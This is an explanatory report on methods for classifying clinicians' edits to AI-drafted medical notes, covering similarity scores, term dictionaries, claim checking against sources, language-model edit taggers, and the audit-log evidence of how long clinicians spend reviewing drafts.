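Calling an edit "substantive" can suggest that the edit was important, that the draft was wrong, and that the model should have done better, when only the first may be true. Coders can avoid this ambiguity by judging each point separately.

- **Significance:** Could the change affect a decision, such as a treatment, a charge or a contractual duty? A scale of none, moderate and high may be enough.
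- **Correctness:** Was the passage right before the edit, and was it right afterwards? Coders need both answers because a reviewer can introduce an error.
- **Source:** Did the information come from material the drafting model had, from somewhere else such as the patient's chart, or from the reviewer's own judgement?

The table applies these questions to some earlier examples.

| Edit | Significance | Draft | Final text | Source |
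|---|---|---|---|---|
| "50 mg" to "25 mg"; the doctor said 25 during the visit | High | Wrong | Right | Recording |
| "50 mg" to "25 mg"; the doctor said 50, then saw a test result | High | Right when written | Right | Chart |
| "due to" to "likely due to"; the doctor said "likely" | Moderate | Wrong | Right | Recording |
| "due to" to "likely due to"; the doctor added the hedge later | Moderate | Matched the visit | Right | Reviewer's judgement |
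| "right arm" to "R arm" | None | Right | Right | Not needed |
| "right arm" to "left arm"; the injury is on the right | High | Right | Wrong | None |

The first two rows have identical text, as do the next two, but only the first and third edits correct a mistake by the model. Most schemes would count the last row as a substantive edit, although the reviewer made the document worse.

Significance is likely to be the hardest of the three to judge consistently. For *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), 12 practising and trainee clinicians judged whether errors that researchers had inserted into medical text were meaningful. Two clinicians judged each of 117 changes, and they agreed on 69.2%. But the panel answered "yes" 80.3% of the time, and two people answering "yes" at random that often would agree on about 68%. For 36 subtler changes, agreement was 36.1%, which is lower than chance. The panel included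 medical students, physiotherapists and a pharmacist as well as doctors, so differences in training may explain some of the disagreement.

When coders disagree this much, averaging their answers hides the problem. It would be better to publish the split and use coders from the same specialty as the notes. An ear, nose and throat surgeon is more likely than a general coder to know whether a reworded finding would change an operation.

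Judging correctness and source also takes time, because the coder has to check the recording and the chart. The nurse practitioners who worked with Jeong and colleagues spent 22.5 hours on 75 judgements, or 18 minutes each. At that rate, two people would need a combined total of about 430 hours to each code all 713 Irvine units. They could both code a random sample of 50 in a combined 30 hours, but the result would be imprecise. If 10 of the 50 edits corrected a mistake by the model, the true share could plausibly be from 11% to 33%.

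## Software that separates changes of meaning from rewording

Classifying edits by hand is too slow for a hospital that produces thousands of notes a month, so researchers have tried to automate it. Their methods range from simple similarity scores to language models that label every edit.

Such a program has to detect small edits that reverse a draft's meaning. Jinoos Yazdany, a rheumatologist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), described a visit at which a patient was having serious side effects from tacrolimus, a drug that suppresses the immune system. They decided to stop the drug, but the ambient scribe wrote "Continue tacrolimus," an error that can be corrected by changing one word. Yazdany's account appears in a set of workshop slides from April 2026 that opens with Lee's *AI in Clinical Practice*.

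### Cosine similarity between whole documents

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors, a and b, point in the same direction:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of the vector a, the square root of a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ². The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Semantic change is 1 minus the cosine between the vectors for the draft and the final text.

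Small and colleagues used this measure at NYU Langone, where residents edited summaries of hospital stays. Their embedding model was BioClinicalBERT, which was further trained on nearly two million clinical notes. They explain that a note about pneumonia is closer to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement. The example suggests that the score mainly reflects a note's subject, so it may change little when a resident corrects "continue tacrolimus" to "stop tacrolimus", because both versions have the same subject.

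Long documents make the problem worse. Suppose that a vector has only two numbers, and that a note's vector is the average of its sentences' vectors. The metoprolol sentence has the vector (1, 0) before the clinician halves the dose and (0.8, 0.6) afterwards. If the note contains only this sentence, the cosine is 0.8 and the semantic change is 20%.

If the note also contains 19 sentences that the clinician leaves alone, each with the vector (1, 0), the note's vector moves from (1, 0) to (0.99, 0.03). The cosine is 0.9995, so the semantic change is 0.05%. Because the note is 20 times as long, normalised edit distance would be about 20 times smaller. The semantic change score is more than 400 times smaller because, for small changes, it depends on the square of the angle between the vectors. Real models combine words in more complicated ways, so their figures will differ.

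Even the 20% for the single sentence may be too high. Embedding models learn which words appear in similar surroundings. "Continue" and "stop" both appear before drug names, and "25" and "50" both appear before "mg", so each pair may have similar vectors. A sentence that loses its "not" may also keep a similar vector, because its other words still indicate the same subject. The Thai bankruptcy amendment discussed earlier would probably get a low score too, since both versions refer to sections of the same law.

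The percentages are also hard to interpret. Small and colleagues report that residents changed 31.5% of the text of AI-written summaries, measured by normalised edit distance, and altered 2.4% of the original meaning. The second figure does not mean that 2.4% of the facts changed. Some embedding models give high cosine similarities even to unrelated texts. An analyst can get a sense of scale by scoring pairs of notes about different patients and pairs that differ only in a dose or a "not".

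A 2022 test on clinical notes suggests that embeddings don't necessarily beat simple counts of character edits. Moramarco and colleagues compared doctors' evaluations of AI-written consultation notes with several automatic scores, including BERTScore, which matches the embeddings of individual words instead of whole documents. Levenshtein distance had the highest correlation with the evaluations. The researchers were surprised that this held even when they compared the AI's note with one the evaluator had written independently in very different words. Newer embedding models may do better.

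Analysts can reduce the effect of length by comparing matched sentences and reporting the largest change. In the example above, the largest change is 20% whether the note has one sentence or twenty. To develop their taxonomy of edits, Jeong and colleagues instead had a language model describe the apparent reason for each edit, then grouped the edits by the embeddings of those descriptions. They found that this isolated the change in meaning better than embedding the notes themselves.

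Another option is to report several kinds of distance together. *A Framework to Monitor Editing of Artificial Intelligence-Generated Medical Documentation* (Garcia-Agundez and colleagues, 2026) uses lexical, semantic and clinical edit distances. Jeong and colleagues describe these distances as coarse indicators that a clinically meaningful edit may be present, and note that they do not identify what changed.

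### Dictionaries of lay and clinical terms

A program can use a dictionary to identify some harmless rewording. If a clinician replaces "high blood pressure" with "hypertension", the program can look up the two terms and confirm that they mean the same thing.

Researchers at UC Irvine did this on a large scale for *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation*. They compared 71,173 pairs of drafted and final note sections by 241 clinicians, using a dictionary of 71,386 matches between lay and clinical terms. The program counted a substitution when a section met two conditions:

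- The draft contained a lay term that was missing from the final text.
- The final text contained the matching clinical term, which was missing from the draft.

It found 7,576 substitutions in 4,114 sections, or 5.8% of the total. The assessment and plan accounted for 59.3% of them, although it made up 34.2% of the sections.

These substitutions account for very little of the editing. The paper reports them as 1.2% of the lay terms that clinicians deleted, but its deletion counts for the four section types total about 1.02 million, which would make the share 0.7%. Either way, clinicians deleted about 99% of those terms without a substitution that the program could confirm.

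Clinicians mostly shortened the notes. The number of lay terms fell by 28.1% between draft and final text, and the number of clinical terms by 29.1%, so lay terms made up almost the same share of the dictionary terms before editing (45.8%) as after (46.1%). The researchers conclude that clinicians consistently shifted the notes towards clinical language, but these totals do not show an overall shift.

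The dictionary's matches also differ in their effect on a note. The two most common substitutions, "therapy" to "treatment" (99 sections) and "medication" to "drug" (96), don't make a note noticeably more technical. Changing "flu shot" to "vaccine" (11 sections) loses information because the reader no longer knows which vaccine the patient had. The program counts all of these as the same kind of edit as "high blood pressure" to "hypertension" (10 sections).

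The two conditions can also produce false matches because the terms need only be in the same section. Suppose a clinician deletes a sentence about a mother's high blood pressure and adds a diagnosis of hypertension for the patient. The program would count this as rewording, although the clinician has recorded a new diagnosis. It would also miss a real substitution of "hypertension" for "high blood pressure" if the draft already contained "hypertension" in another sentence, because the clinical term would not be new.

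A dictionary of medical synonyms is therefore better at finding one kind of stylistic edit than substantive ones. It would not flag the halved metoprolol dose or the change from "continue" to "stop". An analyst could use it to remove confirmed synonyms before measuring the remaining edits, but this would have removed very few edits at Irvine.

### Counting words that express doubt

Word lists can also show whether edits make a text more or less certain. The Irvine team used them in *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, which covered 62,811 pairs of note sections. The program first matched similar sentences in the draft and the final text. In each changed sentence, it then compared the words the clinician had removed with their replacements.

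The removed words included 6,990 hedging terms, and the replacements included 10,381, an increase of 49%. But the replacements were also 43% longer, averaging 5.45 words per section compared with 3.8. The frequency of hedging terms therefore rose only slightly, from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words.

The table gives the full results of the program's scoring for certainty, mentioned in the previous section.

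| Effect of the edits | Sections | Share of all sections |
|---|---|---|
| Less certain | 3,440 | 5.5% |
| More certain | 2,516 | 4.0% |
| No overall change in certainty | 612 | 1.0% |
| No edits to hedging terms | 56,243 | 89.5% |

The shift towards uncertainty was statistically significant but small, and the list may have exaggerated it. Of its 536 terms, 386 make a statement less certain and only 46 make it more certain, so a longer replacement is likely to push the score towards uncertainty whatever the clinician intended. The list also includes everyday words such as "or" and "if", which adds to the problem. But the most common swap, from "likely" to "possibly" (71 times), does weaken the claim.

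The analysis of direction covered only sentences that the clinician had partly rewritten. New sentences contained another 77,981 hedging terms, more than seven times as many as the replacements, but had no matching draft text for comparison.

The program may also have missed some real changes when it matched sentences. It treated two sentences as identical if their similarity score was at least 97 out of 100. If that score counts characters, adding "likely" to a 120-character sentence could leave the score just over 97, and the program would ignore the new hedge. It would also ignore a changed dose in the same sentence.

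A similar list could help lawyers find contract edits that weaken an obligation, such as "must" becoming "may". But the program would also have to check the surrounding words, because "The lender may disclose the data" and "The lender may not disclose the data" both contain "may", although only the first permits disclosure.

### Checking every claim against the source

Similarity scores and word lists use only the draft and the final text. To decide whether an edit corrected an error, a program also needs the recording, the chart or another source.

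One approach uses entailment. A source entails a claim if anyone who accepts the source must also accept the claim. A recording in which the doctor says "We'll stop the tacrolimus today" entails "Tacrolimus discontinued" and contradicts "Continue tacrolimus". The recording neither entails nor contradicts a claim about the patient's kidney function.

A program could use this to classify edits in four steps:

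1. Split the draft and the final text into individual claims.
2. Search the source for evidence about each claim.
3. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or not found.
4. Match the draft's claims with those in the final text, and compare their labels.

The table shows how the labels could correspond to types of edit. It uses an invented extension of Yazdany's example, in which the doctor stops the drug during the recorded visit and the patient mentions a tremor.

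| Draft | Final text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Continue tacrolimus" | "Stop tacrolimus" | Corrects a false statement |
| Tremor missing | "Tremor on tacrolimus" | Corrects an omission |
| "Stop tacrolimus" | "Discontinue tacrolimus" | Neutral |
| "Stop tacrolimus" | "Continue tacrolimus" | Harmful |
| "Came by bus" | Deleted | Neutral, unless the detail matters |
| Kidney result missing | Kidney result added | Unknown without the chart |
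| "Continue tacrolimus" | "Continue tacrolimus" | Retained error |

The main advantage of this approach, shown in the last row, is that it can find errors the reviewer left in. Comparisons of the two texts miss these errors, but a fact-checker also examines unchanged claims.

The method still has trouble with edits that the source does not support. If a reviewer adds a correct kidney result that arrived after the visit, the program will mark it "not found" in the recording, so it should not treat "not found" as wrong. Someone must also judge how important each deleted claim was, because the program cannot determine this from the source.

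### How accurately MedVAL finds unsafe text

*Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (Aali, Bikia and colleagues, 2025) describes how to train models to check medical text against its source. The method, MedVAL, grades a whole text from 1 to 4 and lists its errors. It does not compare a draft with a final version, but its results give some idea of how reliable such a comparison could be.

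| Level | Risk | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | No expert review needed |
| 2 | Low | Expert review optional |
| 3 | Moderate | Expert must review |
| 4 | High | Expert must rewrite |

The training needs no labels from physicians. One language model writes a clean version of a text and a second version with deliberate errors, which range from harmless to dangerous. Another model then grades both. The researchers keep an example only if the grades are close to the intended amount of damage, using this score:

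Consistency = 1 − [c² + (p − δ)² + (p − c − δ)²] ÷ 6

Here δ is the intended damage (0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1), and c and p are the grades for the clean and damaged versions on the same scale. The first two terms penalise wrong grades, and the third penalises a wrong gap between them. Dividing by 6, the largest possible total, keeps the score between 0 and 1.

The researchers kept examples that scored at least 0.9. Suppose the first model was meant to introduce moderate errors (0.67), and the second graded the clean version 0 and the damaged one 0.33. The score is 0.96, so the example stays in the training data even though the models differ by one risk level. If the damaged version had been graded 0, the score would have been 0.85 and the example would have been excluded. A one-level difference can matter because MedVAL treats levels 1 and 2 as safe and levels 3 and 4 as unsafe.

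To test the method, 12 physicians graded 840 AI-written texts from six tasks, such as summarising radiology reports and drafting treatment plans from conversations. The researchers had asked for errors in many of the texts to cover every level of risk, and the physicians did not know which ones.

The table shows how two of the models performed before and after training when they only had to separate safe texts from unsafe ones.

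| Model | Unsafe texts flagged | Safe texts passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 83.5% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o after training | 79.2% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 85.8% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-4B after training | 83.9% | 75.2% |

Training made both models raise fewer false alarms but miss more unsafe texts. GPT-4o missed about one in five after training, up from one in six. A hospital might accept this when estimating average quality but not when looking for dangerous notes.

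The four-level task was harder. Training raised GPT-4o's average F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, from 54.5% to 58.7%. On the texts that several physicians had graded, Aali and colleagues found that GPT-4o was no more than 5 points worse than a single physician. The physician had an advantage, because that physician's grade also counted towards the majority decision used as the correct answer. But the sample was small, with only 90 texts across six tasks.

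Physicians agreed well on the four levels overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to Fleiss' kappa) of 0.848. Agreement was much lower, at 0.560, on whether a one-line question accurately summarised a patient's message. The models also did poorly on that task, but some of their apparent errors may be cases with no clear right answer.

The test contained a far higher proportion of unsafe text than a hospital's drafts normally would. At UC Davis, physicians reported a serious error in 5.3% of the drafts they checked. At that rate, 1,000 drafts would include 53 unsafe ones. A checker as accurate as the trained GPT-4o would flag 42 of those and 89 of the 947 safe drafts, so about two-thirds of its alarms would be false. These numbers are rough because the two studies defined serious errors differently. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and a current model should do better.

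Using the checker on both versions of a note adds another problem, because it can make a mistake on either one. Suppose a draft contains a dangerous error that the clinician fails to correct. The checker has a 79% chance of flagging the error in the draft and a 21% chance of missing it in the final note. If the two results are independent, both will happen about 16% of the time, and the clinician will appear to have corrected an error that is still there. The true figure may be lower, since a model will often make the same mistake on two nearly identical texts.

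A single grade can also hide the fact that a reviewer fixed one error and introduced another. If a clinician corrects the tacrolimus instruction but enters a dangerous dose of another drug, the note may be at level 4 both before and after the edits. Checking individual claims would identify the correction and the new error separately.

### VeriFact and the limits of the record

VeriFact, described by Chung and colleagues in 2026, checks facts in AI-written patient documents against the electronic health record. Its companion dataset, VeriFact-BHC, contains claims from hospital-course summaries written by clinicians. Jeong and colleagues used this dataset for the support axis of their taxonomy.

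The clinicians who checked the claims all agreed on fewer than two-thirds of them, so there is no clear way to measure a program's accuracy on the rest.

Edits and claims also do not correspond one to one. A clinician might change "Continue tacrolimus 1 mg for kidney transplant" to "Stop tacrolimus because of tremor". This could count as one edit, but it affects claims about the treatment, the dose, the reason for taking the drug and the side effect. When Jeong and colleagues tested their software on the dataset, they could use only edits whose text overlapped with at least one claim. In one set, 150 edits overlapped with 236 claims.

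Missing records can make a true statement look unsupported. The summaries came from MIMIC-III, a public collection of hospital data that may not include everything the original clinicians knew. Jeong and colleagues warn that this may have inflated the number of ungrounded statements. A hospital that checks notes against only part of the chart would have the same problem.

### Language models that label edits

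A language model can also label edits directly. It reads the draft, the final text and the source, then lists the changes and assigns each a category. Unlike a similarity score, this produces a list that a person can check.

Fang and colleagues' weighted edit distance also relies on a language model. It breaks edits down by the things they refer to, the relationships between those things and the role each plays in the sentence. They designed it partly because overlap scores such as ROUGE and BLEU stay high when a writer overstates a scientific claim. But it produces a single number, so a reader can't tell whether it reflects one serious correction or many small ones.

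Jeong and colleagues built an edit tagger that uses GPT-5.5 to apply the three-axis taxonomy described in the previous section. They compared its labels with the majority view of three nurse practitioners on two axes, and with the VeriFact-BHC clinicians' judgements on the third. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the sample sizes.

| Label | Agreement with experts | Plausible range |
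|---|---|---|
| Clinical or non-clinical | 18 of 24 (75%) | 55% to 88% |
| Grounded or ungrounded | 117 of 150 (78%) | 71% to 84% |
| Global or personal | 13 of 25 (52%) | 34% to 70% |

The figure for grounded edits comes from drafts by one small model, Gemma-3-4B-IT. The 52% for global or personal edits is close to the 50% expected by chance, and Jeong and colleagues treat those labels as less reliable than the others.

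The 75% for clinical edits may be less impressive than it looks, because most of the edits may have been clinical. In a separate sample of 25 simulated edits, nurse practitioners judged that 21 changed clinical content. If the tagger's sample had a similar mix, a program that labelled every edit "clinical" would have been right about 84% of the time.

All the edits in these tests were simulated by GPT-5.5, which rewrote AI drafts to match clinicians' summaries, changing first the facts and then the style. The tagger used the same model, which might make these edits easier for it to classify. When Jeong and colleagues repeated part of their work with Claude Opus 4.8 doing the filtering, their main results largely held. This suggests the tagger does not depend entirely on GPT-5.5 recognising its own work, but it does not show how well either model labels a busy clinician's edits.

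Software can also label physicians' feedback on a draft. According to Yazdany's slides, UCSF is building language models to find serious safety problems in the feedback physicians submit through the scribe app. A physician's comment can explain what was wrong with the draft, so the model has less to infer. However, physicians can report only the errors they notice.

Errors in labelling also distort comparisons between products. Suppose a tagger is right 78% of the time for both grounded and ungrounded edits. The share it reports as ungrounded will be:

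Reported share = 0.22 + 0.56 × true share

If 10% of one vendor's edits and 30% of another's are ungrounded, the tagger will label about 28% and 39% as ungrounded, so the gap between the vendors will appear to be 11 percentage points instead of 20.

An analyst who knows the error rates can reverse the formula and recover the true shares. But the 78% comes from simulated edits to one model's drafts, and the tagger may be more accurate for one label than for the other. A hospital would first need people to label a random sample of its own edits, with enough grounded and ungrounded edits to estimate both error rates.

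## Review time and keystrokes as evidence of attention

An audit log may help distinguish a doctor who checked a draft and rightly changed nothing from one who signed it unread, because it can record when each doctor opened the draft, what else they opened and when they signed. Comparing the draft with the signed text cannot do this, since the two are identical in both cases. Hospitals keep these logs to investigate improper access to patients' records, and researchers have also used them to estimate how clinicians spend their time.

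### Turning time stamps into minutes

A log records when each event happened but not how long anything took, so the analyst has to work out durations from the gaps between events. In this invented log, a doctor reviews a draft that contains the metoprolol sentence.

| Time | Event | Gap before next event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Opens the draft | 80 s |
| 10:01:20 | Opens the medication list | 30 s |
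| 10:01:50 | Returns to the draft | 4 s |
| 10:01:54 | Changes the dose from 50 to 25 | 240 s |
| 10:05:54 | Signs the note | – |

The simplest measure is the time from opening the note to signing it, which is 5 minutes 54 seconds here. This includes any interruptions, so the doctor may have spent the last four minutes rereading the note or talking to a nurse.

Analysts therefore set an idle limit, the longest gap they treat as continuous work, and decide how to handle longer gaps. *Characterizing electronic health record usage patterns of inpatient medicine residents* counted only gaps of up to five minutes. Sinha, Stevens and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Electronic Health Record Use in the Pediatric ICU*, set the limit at one minute and counted the first minute of any longer gap. The table applies both methods to the invented log.

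| Idle limit | Longer gaps dropped | Longer gaps counted up to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4 s | 19 s |
| 1 minute | 34 s | 2 min 34 s |
| 90 seconds | 1 min 54 s | 3 min 24 s |
| 5 minutes | 5 min 54 s | 5 min 54 s |

The same log gives a review time of anywhere from 4 seconds to almost 6 minutes, and it doesn't show which is right. The best estimate is 1 minute 54 seconds if the doctor read the draft for 80 seconds and later took a phone call, or 5 minutes 54 seconds if they reread the whole note before signing.

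The analyst also has to assign each gap to an activity. The 30 seconds in the medication list would probably count as chart review. If gaps longer than 90 seconds are dropped, that leaves 84 seconds of "time in notes". A doctor who checks a draft against the chart can therefore appear to spend less time on the note than one who only reads the draft.

Studies differ widely on these choices. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviewed 102 studies. Where researchers calculated active time themselves, they used idle limits ranging from 30 seconds to 5 minutes. Of the 58 studies that measured active time, 24 neither explained how they defined it nor cited a definition.

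### Vendor summaries and raw logs

Many hospitals rely on figures from the company that makes their record system. Epic, a large American vendor, has a dashboard, Signal, that reports each clinician's average time in notes, messages and other activities. According to *National trends in oncology specialists’ EHR inbox work, 2019-2022*, Signal stops counting after 5 seconds without a mouse movement, keystroke or click. Cerner, another vendor, counts time as active if logged events are less than 45 seconds apart, or if a minute contains more than 15 keystrokes, 3 clicks or 1,700 pixels of mouse movement.

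Signal's 5-second limit is less strict than the 5-second row in the table above because Signal counts small mouse movements as activity, and a raw log may not record them. *Creating Conversion Factors from EHR Event Log Data* (Magon, Helkey and colleagues, 2023) compared 53.7 million raw events from 242 primary care physicians with the physicians' Signal figures. The idle limit that best reproduced Signal's result ranged from 90 seconds for one activity to 360 seconds for "pajama time", Epic's name for work outside normal hours. An analyst therefore can't use a single rule to convert between raw-log times and Signal times.

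The 5-second limit measures review poorly because people can read without using the mouse or keyboard. If a 300-word draft fits on one screen, a doctor might read it for 75 seconds without scrolling or typing, and Signal would count only the first few seconds. It would count the whole period for a distracted doctor who kept moving the mouse. Rule and colleagues found 17 studies that warned of undercounting, with reading as a typical example.

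Signal's averages also can't show how long a doctor spent on a particular note. KLAS, a healthcare technology research firm, points out that a disengaged user can look like a highly efficient one on measures such as total time in the system.

Researchers quoted by EHRIntelligence want a standard, vendor-independent measure that has been checked against direct observation. They concede that developing one would be expensive and would still require the vendors' help.

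### Checking logs against recordings and observers

Only 8 of the 102 studies in Rule and colleagues' review reported validating their measures, and only one of those compared log-based time with screen recordings.

Sinha and colleagues made such a comparison in a children's intensive care unit at Stanford. They compared the log with recordings of what 31 clinicians did in the record system over a total of 91 clinician-days. The table gives the median per clinician per day.

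| Measure | Audit log | Screen recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Total time logged in | 61 min | 63 min |
| Active time | 10 min | 47 min |

The log was accurate for total time but not for active time. With a one-minute idle limit, it missed most of the activity that the researchers saw in the recordings. However, the researchers' figure of 47 minutes is probably too high, because it includes any absence that ended before the system locked the screen, which took 5 to 15 minutes. A four-minute absence, for example, counted as active time.

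The two measures of active time had a correlation of 0.72, so the log could help identify a clinician's busier days even though it greatly undercounted the minutes.

*Evaluating the Impact of a Point-of-Care Cardiometabolic Clinical Decision Support Tool* compared logs with times observers recorded at 101 clinic visits. Physicians' log-in times differed from the observed times by an average of 0.2 minutes, but the standard deviation was 1.5 minutes, so errors of a minute or more were common. Some of this may be the observers' own error. A 1.5-minute error matters little in measuring a day's work, but it is longer than the 75 seconds many people would need to read a 300-word draft.

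These studies tested whether logs record the time people spend using the system. A screen recording shows which text was on display, but not whether anyone was reading it.

### Studies that time the review of AI drafts

Most studies of ambient scribes report total documentation time. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a study of more than 1,800 scribe users at five US institutions that found scribes saved 16 minutes a day. *Ambient Listening in Clinical Practice* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average time per note fell from 6.46 to 5.45 minutes for 31 physicians after three months, although their notes became about 7% longer. A scribe reduces typing but adds a draft to read, so a fall in total time does not show how long clinicians spend reading.

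Clinicians' own estimates are not a good substitute for logged time. Harvey, Morita and colleagues, in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, report that most clinicians in a Hawaii pilot thought they were saving hours of work a week outside clinic hours. In the Signal data, that work fell by only 3.6 minutes a day, which was not statistically significant. The figures are not fully comparable because the survey covered everyone and the Signal analysis covered only frequent users.

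Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, came closer to isolating review. They measured the time between a clinician's first and last edit to each draft at Capio, a Swedish healthcare provider. The median was 93 seconds and the mean was 226 seconds. The mean was higher partly because some clinicians left drafts open and finished them later. The researchers excluded 2,247 notes with editing times over three hours. Lowering this cut-off to 30 minutes only reduced the median to 87 seconds.

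This clock misses any reading before the first edit or after the last. In the invented log above, it would record the few seconds spent replacing 50 with 25, but none of the 80 seconds the doctor may have spent reading the draft.

It also provides no information about drafts that clinicians left unchanged, where evidence of attention is most needed. Capio's clinicians generated 138,196 notes with no recorded editing time, or 37% of the total by the paper's counts, though the figure in its text is about 42%. Sanmark and colleagues could not tell whether clinicians had accepted these drafts, discarded them or edited them later in the record system.

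Other studies start and stop the clock at different points:

- In *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, clinicians in primary care spent time equal to 15.2% of the consultation on reviewing and editing the AI's note. For a ten-minute visit, that would be about a minute and a half.
- *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. This is almost three times Capio's median but only about 20% more than its mean.
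- Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, filmed nine physicians in Toronto during mock visits. The physicians took an average of 209 seconds to finish the note after the conversation when they used a scribe, and 155 seconds when they did not. The difference fell just short of statistical significance, and some of the extra time may have been spent waiting for the draft.

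Studies of patient messages can separate reading from writing more easily, because the record system logs when a clinician opens a message and when they start to reply. In *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds for physicians who received AI drafts first, and from 21 to 22 seconds for those without drafts. The first group's median reply time fell from 70 to 60 seconds, then rose to 65 in the next period. The extra reading time is consistent with physicians looking at the drafts, as is the longer delay before replying in the Dutch study described earlier.

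These differences are small compared with the variation between clinicians. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages*, the Stanford pilot study mentioned earlier, reports a non-significant average rise of 6.7 seconds in clinicians' reading time, with a standard deviation of 85.6 seconds.

### The reading-time floor

Even an imprecise log can sometimes show that a doctor did not have time to read a draft:

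Minimum reading time = number of words ÷ reading speed

At 240 words a minute, a 300-word note takes 75 seconds to read. A doctor who signs it 15 seconds after opening it would have to read five times as fast, at 1,200 words a minute, to finish it, so they almost certainly did not read it in full in those 15 seconds.

A signature after 60 seconds is much weaker evidence, because reading the note in that time requires only 300 words a minute. An analyst who wants few false alarms should use a fast reader's speed. At 400 words a minute, the minimum reading time for this note would be 45 seconds.

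Akhlaghi and colleagues used nearly the same reading speed, 238 words a minute, to estimate the time saved in Melbourne. They assumed that the doctors read every word of every draft, which would take about 45 seconds per note. The estimated saving would be too low if some doctors skipped parts of the drafts.

A doctor who signs below the floor may still have reviewed the note responsibly:

- **Skimming:** The doctor may have read the treatment plan closely and skipped a standard paragraph that they see in every note. They did not read the note in full, but they may have checked the part most likely to harm the patient.
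- **Earlier reading:** The doctor may have read the draft an hour before, then reopened it only to sign. They may also have read it on a phone or in the scribe's own app, which the analyst's log may not cover.
- **Knowing the facts:** A doctor who has just seen the patient may need only a glance to confirm a diagnosis or a dose. This does not help with a sentence that they never look at.

Analysts can account for some earlier reading by adding up all the time the doctor had the draft open before signing. They should use elapsed time, because a 5-second idle limit would exclude much of the time spent reading.

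Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, measured documentation time in Stanford's emergency department with an Epic log that had a 5-second limit. Notes written with a scribe had a median of 8,628 characters, or about 1,400 words, which would take about six minutes to read, but the median documentation time during the shift was 152 seconds. A hospital that compared these two figures without accounting for the limit would probably accuse most of its doctors of signing notes unread.

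That conclusion would be unjustified, because notes written without the scribe would fail the same test. They were slightly longer and had a median documentation time of 215 seconds. Much of the text may come from templates and imported test results, which doctors have little reason to read word by word. The floor should therefore count only the AI-drafted words.

### Why a long interval does not show reading

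The reading-time floor can show that a reviewer spent too little time to read a draft, but it can't confirm that a reviewer read it. A doctor who signs a 300-word draft after ten minutes had time to read it, but may have spent those ten minutes with another patient. Rule and colleagues describe the same ambiguity for a three-minute gap, when a clinician could have been reading or have stepped away.

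Time away from the screen is common. In the recordings that Sinha and colleagues watched, 24% of logged-in time was inactivity that ended in an automatic lockout. That figure excludes shorter absences, so the true share of time away was probably higher.

A mandatory wait does not ensure that clinicians read the draft. Capio's scribe requires a review period before they can transfer a note to the patient's record, but they can spend that time answering email. The wait also makes the log less useful, because it removes the very short intervals that would have identified unread notes.

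### Keystrokes, scrolling and opened sources

Other events in the log can help show what happened during an interval. In this invented example, three doctors sign the same 300-word draft without changing it.

| Doctor | Time to signature | Keystrokes | Scrolling | Source opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 s | 0 | None | None |
| B | 4 min | 0 | None | None |
| C | 2 min | 0 | To the end | Recording, at the discussion of the dose |

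The edit distance is zero for all three doctors. The log shows that doctor A did not read the whole draft in that session, but it is unclear what doctor B did. Only doctor C left good evidence of checking the draft. Combining these signals into one "engagement score" would hide the difference, since a long absence could raise the score as much as replaying the recording.

Keystrokes mainly measure typing, so they can't identify a reviewer who rightly changes nothing. They can reveal work that doesn't show in the final text, such as when a clinician changes a dose and then changes it back.

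**Scrolling** can show that a reviewer reached the end of a long draft. In the Toronto study, Murray and colleagues found that typing time fell from 329 to 99 seconds when physicians used a scribe, while scrolling time rose from 10 to 40 seconds. This is consistent with physicians switching from writing notes to reading them. But scrolling does not prove reading, because a reviewer may scroll only to find the signature button, and a short draft may not require scrolling at all.

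**Opening the source** is the strongest of the three signals that a reviewer who made no changes was paying attention. The source could be a transcript, a medication list, body-camera footage or, for a lawyer, a case cited in a brief. According to *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia*, audit logs record which parts of a patient's chart a clinician viewed and when, so they can show whether the clinician saw an important note immediately or hours later.

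Consulting a source during review is most convincing as evidence of attention when the source matches a claim in the draft. A doctor who opens the medication list while reviewing a dose may be checking the dose or preparing to order another drug. There are fewer other likely reasons to replay the part of the recording where the patient discusses the dose.

The absence of this signal is much weaker evidence than its presence. A doctor who remembers the visit may check the whole draft from memory, or the source may be unavailable. Capio's scribe does not store audio, so clinicians can't replay a conversation. In the Hawaii pilot, the vendor kept recordings and transcripts for 30 days.

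### Whether these signals track errors caught

None of the log studies described here tested whether reviewers who spent longer on a draft, scrolled further or opened more sources caught more of its errors. Sanmark and colleagues could not tell whether clinicians' edits were needed for patient safety or reflected their style preferences.

In the closest evidence, Moramarco and colleagues found a link between editing time and omissions in mock consultations. This does not show that a doctor who spends longer on a given note will find more of its errors.

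A direct test would record all these signals while doctors reviewed drafts with known errors, including some planted by researchers. It should also include correct drafts, because otherwise a doctor who changes everything would look like an excellent reviewer.

### Privacy and monitoring staff

Record systems already have to keep audit logs, so a hospital can measure review time without installing new surveillance software. But staff may reasonably object that their employer collected the data to investigate improper access and is now using it to judge how they work.

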